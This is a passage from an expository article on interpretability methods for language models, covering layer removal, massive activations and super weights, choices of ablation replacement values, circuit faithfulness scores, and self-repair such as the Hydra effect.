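### The scoring method changes the map

Song and colleagues found that the scoring method affects the results even when the questions stay the same. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Two of their three scoring methods compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, without having it generate any text. In the third, the model generates text freely until it reaches an answer.

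When the models were scored by comparing probabilities, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and late layers also caused substantial drops. The weights and exam questions were the same each time, so the knowledge the exam requires can't have moved between layers. The two sets of results therefore can't both show where it is stored.

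Song and colleagues think that generation exposes the role of deeper layers in reasoning and in keeping a long answer consistent. Part of the difference could arise simply because a generated answer gives errors many chances to occur, while choosing between four options takes one comparison. If removing a layer added a 1% chance of an error at each token, a 50-token answer would go wrong about 39% of the time.

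Their results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show why a second measure helps. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35, and they describe the model's reasoning as highly dependent on such layers. Garcia (2026) measured the same model's perplexity on Wikipedia text in *No Free Swap*, a study of how to choose layers for removal. Removing layer 17 raised perplexity by 2.5%, but removing layer 6 raised it by 73.9%, so the model also depends on layer 6 to predict ordinary text.

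### A few enormous numbers

Unusually large activations may explain why removing a single early layer can break a whole model. An activation here is one number in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that Llama 2 7B has up to four activations that are far larger than all the others. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. They are always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of the second layer and stay nearly constant until close to the end of the model.

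The values of these massive activations also hardly depend on the text. Across 100 long passages, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. So they can't carry much information about a particular prompt, but the attention heads rely on them. A head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens available to it, even when none of them is relevant. In the layers after the massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the few tokens that have them, which are called attention sinks. If the sinks vanish, that attention shifts to other tokens, and the heads start mixing in content that would normally have had little effect on their output.

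Sun and colleagues changed only the massive activations, once, in the layer where they first appear. In one experiment they set these activations to zero, and in another they set them to their average values. The accuracy figures below are averages over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
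|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no harm at all.

Neither zero nor a fixed average carries any information about the prompt, so the collapse when the layer is zeroed must come from spoofing, as it did for layer A in the toy model. Sun and colleagues compare the massive activations to bias terms.

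Skipping the second layer of Llama 2 7B removes whatever it contributes to these activations, along with everything else the layer adds. The probability of "Paris" would very likely collapse, and it would do so whether or not the layer had anything to do with the Eiffel Tower. (Whether average values rescue whole layers as well as they rescue these four numbers is a separate question, which experiments on replacement values address.)

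### A single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations back to individual parameters, which they call super weights. They found one in Llama 7B, in the matrix that produces the output of the third layer's MLP block. Setting it to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.11% to 35.14%. When they instead zeroed 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

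In Llama 2 7B, the super weight writes to coordinate 2533 in the second layer, and in Llama 2 13B it writes to coordinate 4743 in the fourth. Sun and colleagues had found massive activations in the same coordinates, starting in the same layers.

However, when Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, Llama 7B recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, and its perplexity was still 721, so some of the harm must reach the output by a route other than the massive activation.

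One of their examples closely resembles the Eiffel Tower experiment. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama 7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 other prompts, removing the weight made "the" about twice as likely, full stops about five times and commas about ten times, because the model had lost its general ability to favour meaningful words over filler. The result for "cold" therefore doesn't show that this single number stores the fact that winter is cold, although the logic of the sweep would imply that it does.

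It would also help to check which token replaces the correct answer. If the model predicts another city instead of "Paris", removing the layer may have changed something about the fact. But if it predicts "the" or a comma on every prompt, removing the layer has probably disrupted computation that all predictions depend on.

### Newer models

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models for which Yu and colleagues had published super weight locations, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951.

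Subramanian and colleagues then repeated the test on five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and found no effect. They take this as evidence that the effect is not universal. But they picked the weights in these models by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause a spike in activations, and had already shown that removing very large weights can be harmless. The result shows that size is a poor guide to finding super weights. The five models may still have super weights elsewhere, as Subramanian and colleagues partly acknowledge.

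Mixture-of-experts models have a similar weakness. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B produce massive activations. Removing those three eliminated the massive activations and collapsed the attention sinks. It also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 89.61% to 42.38%, while removing randomly chosen experts made no difference. Mixtral has only one such expert, in layer 1, where Zhang and colleagues had found one of that model's cornerstone blocks.

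Perplexity and accuracy can give opposite impressions of how bad a collapse is. Su and colleagues removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long reasoning. Perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, which suggests mild damage, but average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and coding fell from 75.64% to 1.81%. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the super weights in OLMo-7B, the pattern was reversed. Perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can still do well on multiple-choice questions when it can no longer write a sentence, because it only has to rank the right option above three others.

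In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues reported in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP block controls massive activations. In some models, the block's output contains them when the coordinate's value is above a threshold, and in others when it is below one. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model.

This mechanism could help explain why removing layers other than the one that writes the massive activations also does damage. If an earlier layer sets the controlling coordinate, removing it might also prevent those activations from forming. None of these studies tested whether this explains the cornerstone blocks at the start of the Llama models, which also have other functions.

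Some newer models still have huge activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the limit of a common 16-bit number format (about 65,500) and turned into infinities. Other developers now try to prevent huge activations. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS has a learned bias that absorbs spare attention, Qwen3-Next uses gates on its attention output, and the training of LongCat-Flash penalises massive activations directly. Removing an early layer might do less general damage in models designed this way, so results from removing layers in Llama 2 may be a poor guide to them.

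### Removing several layers

Removing one layer at a time also understates the layers' combined effect. Garcia removed layers from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and, when intact, a perplexity of 19.19 on Wikipedia text.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Increase | Increase if the effects were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.17 | 5.1% | – |
| 15 | 20.23 | 5.4% | – |
| 13 | 20.43 | 6.5% | – |
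| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 22.3% | 18.0% |

The last column shows the product of the single-layer effects, because adding losses multiplies perplexities. The actual damage is greater than this product in both cases. Garcia attributes this to each removal slightly disturbing the input to later layers, which makes the next removal more damaging. The same pattern would appear if layers could partly compensate for each other's removal.

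Damage also builds up in larger models as more layers are removed. The best single removal Garcia found in Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity by 9.2%, but the best set of five raised it by 57.2%. If several layers share a fact, removing them one at a time could therefore understate how much the model depends on the group.

Removing more layers doesn't always do more damage. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 1 raised perplexity from 12.09 to 14.88, and removing layers 1 and 2 raised it to 63.20. When Garcia removed layer 3 as well, perplexity fell to 25.60. With layers 1 and 2 gone, layer 3 was evidently making the predictions worse, perhaps because its input was unlike anything it had received in training.

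## Experiments that change what replaces the removed output

Skipping a layer replaces its output with a vector of zeros, but researchers can insert any other vector. In Llama 2, replacing the massive activations with their averages did far less damage than replacing them with zeros, though these activations are only a handful of unusual numbers. Trying several replacements for the output of a whole attention head or MLP block helps separate the damage caused by losing that output from the damage caused by the replacement.

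### Five replacement values

Let c(x) be the component's normal output on prompt x, M(x) the intact model's prediction, and M(x; a) the model's prediction when the vector a replaces c(x). Let D be a set of reference prompts that the experimenter chooses.

| Ablation | Replacement a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the model do if this component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Average of c(x′) over every x′ in D | Does it matter how the output on this prompt differs from the average? |
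| Resample | c(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | What if the output belonged to some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual | c(x*), where x* is x with a chosen detail changed | Does the output carry that detail? |
| Optimal | The constant a that minimises the average of loss(M(x; a), M(x)) over D | How well could the model do if this output were the same on every prompt? |

Zero ablation removes everything the component adds, including any part that is the same on every prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses ablation to make models smaller. Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a bias term.

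The mean can be a vector that the component never produces. If one coordinate of its output is always either 1 or −1, the mean of that coordinate may be 0, which later layers may not process sensibly. Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant replacement if the rest of the network is linear in this output and the loss is squared error. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

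Resample ablation avoids that problem, because each replacement is a real output of the component. However, it comes from a different prompt and may contradict everything else in the network. Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict by using a prompt that shares most of its words with the original. The price is that the replacement still carries whatever the two prompts have in common, which is why Li and Janson call it a partial ablation. It also takes some ingenuity to write suitable pairs of prompts, and for some tasks it may be impossible. (Many papers use "resample ablation" for both methods, so it is worth checking whether the second prompt is random or matched.)

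### The reference prompts decide what the experiment tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) emphasise in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference prompts. If all the prompts are English sentences about landmarks, for example, the replacement still contains whatever the component normally contributes to such sentences.

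In the toy model from earlier, layer B holds the Eiffel Tower fact. It adds 4 to the "Paris" logit on prompts about the tower and nothing on other prompts. Mean-ablating B on the same target prompt gives different results depending on which reference prompts are used to compute the average. If they are ten different wordings of the Eiffel Tower question, B's average output is still 4, so "Paris" keeps its probability of 0.86 and B looks irrelevant. If half the reference prompts are about the tower, the average is 2 and the probability falls to 0.45. If only one in ten is, the average is 0.4 and the probability falls to 0.14.

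Layer A adds 5 to one coordinate on every prompt, so its average there is 5 whichever prompts are in the set. Mean and resample ablation therefore leave its output unchanged and correctly indicate that it doesn't store the fact, whereas zero ablation made it look as important as layer B.

Counterfactual ablation makes the choice of what to vary explicit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe three options for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Taking the replacement from an Italian version of the sentence tests where the model represents the language. Taking it from "The Louvre is in" tests where it represents the landmark and recalls its location. Switching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" tests which attribute of the Colosseum the model looks up. None of these experiments would detect a component that only signals that the answer is a place, because that information is the same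 in both prompts of each pair.

For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a reasonable reference set would contain sentences of the same form about landmarks in many other cities. The Louvre would be a bad counterfactual because it is also in Paris. A component that raises the logit for "Paris" on both prompts would give nearly the same output on each, so swapping the outputs would have little effect even if the component stored the fact.

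### Comparing the replacements on one task

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task that interpretability researchers have studied closely. The model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". GPT-2 small, which does this well, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block, so there are 156 components to ablate one at a time. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each sentence with different random names.

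They measured damage as the KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions. This is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability after ablation. The divergence is zero if ablation leaves every probability unchanged. Unlike the drop in the correct answer's probability, it includes changes to all tokens, and it counts a change as damage even if the prediction improves.

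| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing the median component's output with a well-chosen constant does only about a ninth as much damage as replacing it with zeros. Sun and colleagues found that using the mean instead of zeros prevented nearly all the damage for massive activations, but that result doesn't carry over to ordinary components, where the mean cuts the average loss by only 31%.

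Li and Janson did not change any component's output at the first position, which holds the same padding token in every prompt. This probably made the zero-ablation figure lower, because the first token is often an attention sink and zeroing the outputs there might have done a lot of general damage.

The last column matters most for locating something. It measures how closely each method's importance ranking of the 156 components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zero ablation scores only 0.590, so it often changes which components rank as important as well as how important they appear. Optimal ablation gives the closest match, at 0.907.

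Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the standard for comparison because they consider it the best of the earlier methods at isolating lost information. It is not a ground truth, because a replacement that names the wrong people can also give later layers misleading information. Its average loss is more than eight times that of optimal ablation, although the two are similar for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap. The correlation shows that two quite different methods rank components in largely the same order, which is encouraging but doesn't show that either ranking is right.

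### Why no other constant does less harm

To prove that optimal ablation gives the lowest loss, let g(a) be the average loss over the reference prompts when the component always outputs a, and let a* be the value of a that minimizes g.

1. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so their losses are g(0) and g(mean). Neither can be lower than g(a*).
2. Resample ablation draws a at random, without regard to the prompt. For any particular draw, the expected loss is g(a).
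3. Its overall loss is therefore an average of values of g, and an average can't be lower than the smallest possible value, g(a*).

For instance, if resampling picks equally often from three vectors with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its average loss is 0.5, while the best constant has a loss of 0.2 or less.

Step 2 requires the replacement to be independent of the prompt, so the proof does not cover counterfactual ablation. In that method, the replacement depends on the prompt and could in principle do less harm than any constant.

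Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component carried about the individual prompt, so Li and Janson count any loss beyond that of optimal ablation as spoofing. If zeros cause a loss of 0.09 and the optimal constant causes 0.01, spoofing accounts for 0.08. The remaining 0.01 is an upper limit on the loss from deletion, because it may still include some spoofing. A component that normally gives strong, exact information may have no neutral value that the rest of the network would process as "unknown".

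In practice there is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, with a separate constant for most token positions. If the search does not reach the true minimum, the loss they report is slightly too high.

### Could a fitted constant hide real importance?

If "The Eiffel Tower is in" is the only reference prompt, the best constant to replace a component's output is its normal output on that prompt. The loss is then exactly zero for every component, including the one that holds the fact. Adding other wordings of the same question barely helps, because a constant that favours "Paris" works for all of them. In the toy model, the search would set B's output to 4.

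Optimal ablation therefore needs reference prompts with many different answers, but averaging over them dilutes the effect of any single fact. Suppose the toy model gets 100 prompts, only one of them about the Eiffel Tower. Zeroing B causes a loss of 1.58 on that prompt and none on the other 99, for an average of 0.016. The average loss with the optimal constant is no higher, so B looks almost useless even though the model can't recall the fact without it. To locate one fact, a researcher should fit the constant on a varied set of prompts and then measure the loss on that fact alone.

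A second problem is that some information stays the same throughout the task. On the indirect-object task, the right answer is always a name. If a component only raises the logits of all names, a constant can replace its output perfectly, so the component's optimal-ablation loss will be close to zero. In Li and Janson's terms, the damage from zeroing it is all spoofing, since its output carries no information about the particular prompt. Miller and colleagues say the choice of ablation depends on what the experimenter wants to know. They recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the answer a name, and mean ablation to study how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one.

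This disagreement matters less for locating facts than it might seem. Li and Janson's definition is more useful for locating the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, because that link is information about particular prompts. It would be less suitable for finding where a model represents that it is answering a geography question.

Li and Janson also acknowledge that the fitted constant may activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task. In the toy model, backup layer C takes over whenever B adds nothing. On a varied set of prompts, the search would choose zero for B, because C then supplies the right answer every time, and B's loss would be zero. They think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since the redundancy would waste capacity. But researchers have found backup attention heads in the indirect-object task, as Heimersheim and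 Nanda note, so the concern applies to the task used for the comparison.

A large optimal-ablation loss is fairly strong evidence that the model needs something prompt-specific from the component, because the search found no constant that could adequately replace the component's output. It doesn't show whether the component stores the fact or passes it along. A loss near zero shows only that some constant can replace the output on these prompts, so the component may still play a part in the answer.

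### Realistic replacements

Zhang and Nanda prefer to replace the removed output with one from a real, closely matched prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend this over zero and mean ablation in most situations, because the matched prompt controls for everything except the detail of interest and tends to keep the model closer to states that occur on normal text.

Zhang and Nanda found some direct evidence for the second reason by corrupting an indirect-object sentence in two ways. They either added random noise to a name's vector or swapped the name for the other one in the sentence. They then looked at the name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to into the prediction. On clean sentences, these heads gave the correct name an average attention of 0.58. After the swap, they behaved the same way, with the roles of the two names exchanged. After the noise, they split their attention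 between the names, 0.26 to 0.21, which they don't normally do. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative, but they extend the concern to any intervention that gives layers inputs unlike those in training, including ablations. They would use noise only when no similar phrase of the same length is available.

The choice of word to change also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name and restored one head at a time, they found at most one of the three name mover heads, whichever measure they used. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method. They suggest trying several choices. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small, specific changes when searching for candidates, and using a much wider range of prompts when confirming that a proposed mechanism accounts for the behaviour.

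Li and Janson doubt that replacement values inside a network should be judged by how realistic they are. A neuron's value can usually be almost predicted from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that would never occur naturally, even if each value is common by itself. Some unnatural combinations are harmless because later layers process them just as they would the original. A natural value can still distort the model's output if it carries information about the wrong prompt. Li and Janson instead judge a replacement by how much avoidable damage it does, which an experimenter can measure, whereas it's hard to say how natural a state has to be.

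The two positions differ less in practice than in principle, because counterfactual and optimal ablation rank components in a similar order. A counterfactual replacement is easier to interpret when good pairs of prompts exist, as they do for landmarks and capitals, because the experimenter knows what changed. Optimal ablation is more useful when such pairs don't exist.

### How much circuit scores depend on the method

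The choice of replacement can matter even more when researchers ablate many components at once. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to perform a task mostly by itself. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. For the indirect-object task, the usual score is the logit difference between the two names after ablation, as a percentage of the difference in the intact model.

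The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got median scores ranging from below 0% to well over 100%. A negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name, and a score above 100% means that it prefers the right one more strongly than the whole model does. They varied three things:

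- Resampling gave lower scores than the mean, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole components.
- Cutting the connections outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole components outside it.
- Ablating every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions where the circuit is supposed to operate.

Smaller details moved the score too. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. It also rose when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by the other. Individual prompts varied enormously, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. (A ratio like this explodes when the intact model has almost no preference between the names, so those outliers may say little about the circuit.)

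These results don't show that circuits are fictional. Ablating most of a model is a severe test, and errors that are small for one component can add up over a hundred, so single-component results may well be more stable. But Miller and colleagues also looked at seven earlier circuit and localisation studies and found that no two used the same method, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

A tiny transformer, compiled from a known program instead of trained, shows why zero ablation and resample ablation can disagree without either being wrong. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head receives the input but uses only the token positions, which are the same for every text. Replacing this input with that of another text keeps the positions intact and does no harm, so the connection is unnecessary under resample ablation.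 It is essential under zero ablation, because zeroing the input removes the positions and breaks the program. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had previously failed to recover the "correct" circuit for this model. Miller and colleagues noticed that this reference circuit was based on zero ablation. When they used one based on resampling, and had all three methods ablate connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

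Li and Janson found the same sensitivity when they searched for the best circuits of a given size. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections left intact, optimal ablation of the rest gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation. They also compared the hand-built indirect-object circuit with the best circuits their search found. Under the older methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this smaller gap as support for optimal ablation, assuming that people who had studied the mechanism so carefully had found most of the important parts. That assumption is plausible, but anyone who doubts the hand-built circuit has little reason to accept the argument.

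### When zero is the mild choice

In these GPT-2 results, zeroing does the most damage on average, and resampling does almost as much. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, November 2026) reports a clearly different order in a small language model of 6.9 million parameters, built to test ideas from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. One module reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. They can communicate only through a shared vector called the workspace. A local question, such as "Where is Jeff?", needs one kind of record. A composition question, such as "Where is the football?", needs both, so one module has to send the holder's name to the other.

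He and Wu ablated the workspace in four such models using three replacements: zeros, the average workspace content for that type of question, and the content from another random input. The choice of replacement hardly mattered on composition questions. The intact models answered between 332 and 404 of 512 correctly, and the ablated models answered between 108 and 140 correctly across all three replacements.

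The answering module needs nothing from the workspace to answer local questions. Over eight runs on these questions, the effect of zero and mean ablation ranged from a loss of 14 correct answers to a gain of 17, while resample ablation reduced the number correct by 8 to 76. The losses from resampling therefore seem to be almost entirely due to spoofing.

Zeros probably had so little effect because of the model's design. The workspace starts as a vector of zeros for every token the model generates, and the modules can also leave it partly or wholly empty later on. The model therefore often encountered zeros during training, where they normally meant that there was no message. A real message from another input, however, could easily make the receiving module look up the wrong person, since messages change which record the module looks up, as He and Wu show elsewhere in the study.

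This fits a prediction Li and Janson had made about ordinary networks. They argued that zero ablation would measure deletion accurately if training had taught the model to treat zero as "no information", for example through dropout, which zeroes random parts of a network during training. They also warned that such training would tend to spread the same work over many components, making the model's behaviour harder to localise.

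One of He and Wu's variants shows that drawback. They gave two models a second route between the modules and zeroed the workspace on half of the training examples. Zeroing the workspace after training made one model lose only 22 of 512 answers and the other only 6. A more carefully chosen replacement suggested more reliance on the workspace than these small losses did.

In that test, He and Wu inserted a message from a second input, chosen so that each explanation predicts a different answer to "Where is the football?". The records in the original input give Jeff the football and place him in the room, with Bill at the hospital. The second input's records give the football to Bill and place him in the kitchen. If the inserted message has no effect, the model should answer "room". If the message contains the final answer, the model should answer "kitchen". If the message contains only Bill's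 name, and the receiving module looks up his location in its own records of the original input, the model should answer "hospital".

In the two models with a second route, inserting the message changed 76 and 134 answers to the "hospital" type, while random noise of the same size changed 3 and 2. Both models were therefore using the workspace, even though they could mostly do without it. In the four main models, which have no second route and had more training, inserting the message raised the share of "hospital" type answers from 0.4% to 97.2%.

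The composition results also show that a component can be necessary without storing the fact. Zero, mean and resample ablation all showed that the workspace was necessary, yet it stores neither where people are nor who holds the football. It is wiped after every token and only carries messages between the modules that read those records. Getting the same result with different replacement values is good evidence that an effect isn't an artefact of one arbitrary vector, but it doesn't show whether a component stores information or only carries it.

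Changing the replacement also doesn't reveal effects that depend on two sites at once if the experimenter alters only one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much such experiments can miss in an idealised case, where the connections between sites are linear plus a constant and a cubic polynomial describes the sites' joint effect on the output. Single-site interventions can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that space of polynomials with two sites, or 71.4% with five. The same percentages of the terms in such a polynomial multiply the activity of different sites together. These figures describe what could be missed in principle, not how often real models contain such interactions. The toy model with backup layer C has an interaction of this kind between B and C, so no constant inserted at B alone can show that both layers hold the fact.

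## Experiments that track backup paths and compensation

In the toy model, backup layer C completely hid the importance of layer B. Real models compensate too, though usually only in part. So if removing a layer barely changes the answer, the layer may have contributed little, or it may have contributed a lot and later parts of the model made up for the loss, which is called self-repair. To tell the two apart, researchers compare what the layer itself contributes to the answer with how much the answer changes when they remove it.

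### Total effect and direct effect

Let Y be the logit of the answer minus the average logit over the vocabulary. McGrath and colleagues take two definitions from the study of causal inference:

total effect = Y(component replaced, everything after it recomputed) − Y(intact model)

direct effect = Y(component replaced, every other component held at its normal output) − Y(intact model)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is easy to calculate because the final state of the residual stream is a sum. If c is the component's normal output at the last token and a is the replacement, the direct effect is (a − c) · w / σ, where w is the direction that raises Y and σ is the number the final normalisation divides by, held at its normal value.

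In the toy model, the two effects on the "Paris" logit can differ in either direction.

| Zeroed layer | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| B, with no backup | −4 | −4 |
| B, with backup C | −4 | 0 |
| A, with no backup | 0 | −4 |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. When B has a backup, self-repair is 0 − (−4) = 4, so C repairs the whole loss. If removing a helpful component lowers the logit by more than its direct effect, the paper calls the extra loss downstream breakage. Layer A is an extreme case because removing it lowers the logit only by stopping B.

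Direct effects can miss the component that retrieves a fact. Only a component at the last token can have a direct effect on the prediction, because an attention head has to carry forward anything written at an earlier position. If an MLP block retrieves "Paris" at "Tower", its direct effect on the prediction after "in" is exactly zero, while the head that copies "Paris" to the last token may have a large one. Comparing a component's direct effect with the drop from zeroing it out can expose compensation, but a large direct effect is no better than a large drop as proof of storage.

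### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of each attention and MLP block, one block at a time, with its outputs from 15 other prompts (resample ablation). After each ablation, they recalculated how much every other block contributed directly to the model's original top answer.

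For most prompts and layers, removing a block lowered the logit by less than the block had been contributing directly. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as this direct effect, since removing a block might also break something later. Two changes further up the model explained the smaller drop.

The first change was in the attention blocks. In the examples they plot, removing the attention block in layer 18 makes the one in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention blocks hardly change. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The second change was in the late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the top answer. They lowered it less when the attention block that promoted the answer was removed.

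At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Repair like this could mislead a sweep. Suppose one block contributes 2 to the "Paris" logit and the model repairs 70% of the loss when that block is removed. The logit then falls by only 0.6. Removing a block that contributes 1 but gets no repair lowers the logit by 1, so that block ranks higher even though it contributes less.

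Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the direct effect of the removed block explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes across prompts. This doesn't mean that the model recovered 92% of the loss. In all layers after the 13th, the average response was smaller than the direct effect, so some of the drop remained visible. The compensation came mostly from attention in earlier layers and almost entirely from MLP blocks by layer 23.

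The researchers who first found backup heads in GPT-2 small suggested that dropout caused them, since training with random parts missing rewards a model for learning spares. But Chinchilla 7B also shows self-repair and was trained without any form of dropout, so dropout isn't required. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by itself, which would reward the same robustness, but they did not test this.

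### Repair by the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside factual prompts and in smaller components. They resample-ablated single attention heads in several model families, running some of the models on a million tokens of ordinary text. Self-repair partly offset the loss of many heads in later layers, even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention or MLP block could compensate.

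The explanation is the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the final state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

If the answer has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than a third of the loss. Calling this a backup would be misleading, because the division amplifies whatever the rest of the model predicts, whether or not it is correct.

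Zero ablation is especially prone to the problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even where that head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

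They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The figure is rough. It covers only the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. They also limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because the raw values were too extreme to average. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

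Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. For the same head, changes later in the model restored almost none of the lost performance on some tokens and more than all of it on others, so the model sometimes did better without the head. The neurons responsible for the repair also varied. When the researchers ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A researcher therefore can't correct a layer sweep by scaling up every drop by the same factor.

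Rushing and Nanda aren't very worried that this will prevent people from finding important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing a good part of their apparent effect. This argument is weaker for a sweep in which several middle layers cause similar small drops, because uneven repair could easily change their ranking.

### Spare parts or released opposition?

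There are two quite different accounts of how later components repair a loss. On one account, suggested by Rushing and Nanda, several heads may be able to do the same job, and a later head does it only if an earlier one hasn't. They found some evidence for this in the indirect-object task. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the earlier name mover heads normally receive, the backup heads began copying names as well. But they note that heads for some basic copying operations don't seem to have backups.

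On the other account, removing a component has a smaller effect because a later component stops counteracting it, and nothing new switches on. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this mechanism explains self-repair much more generally.

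They asked Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to judge factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved the activity of these neurons in steps towards its value on the partner statement, and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each step:

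contribution = baseline + γλ

λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish the two statements, and −1 when they have fully swapped values. A backup component that switches on at some point would produce a flat line followed by a rise. A component that responds in proportion to the signal produces a straight line, and if γ is negative, it opposes the signal even in the intact model.

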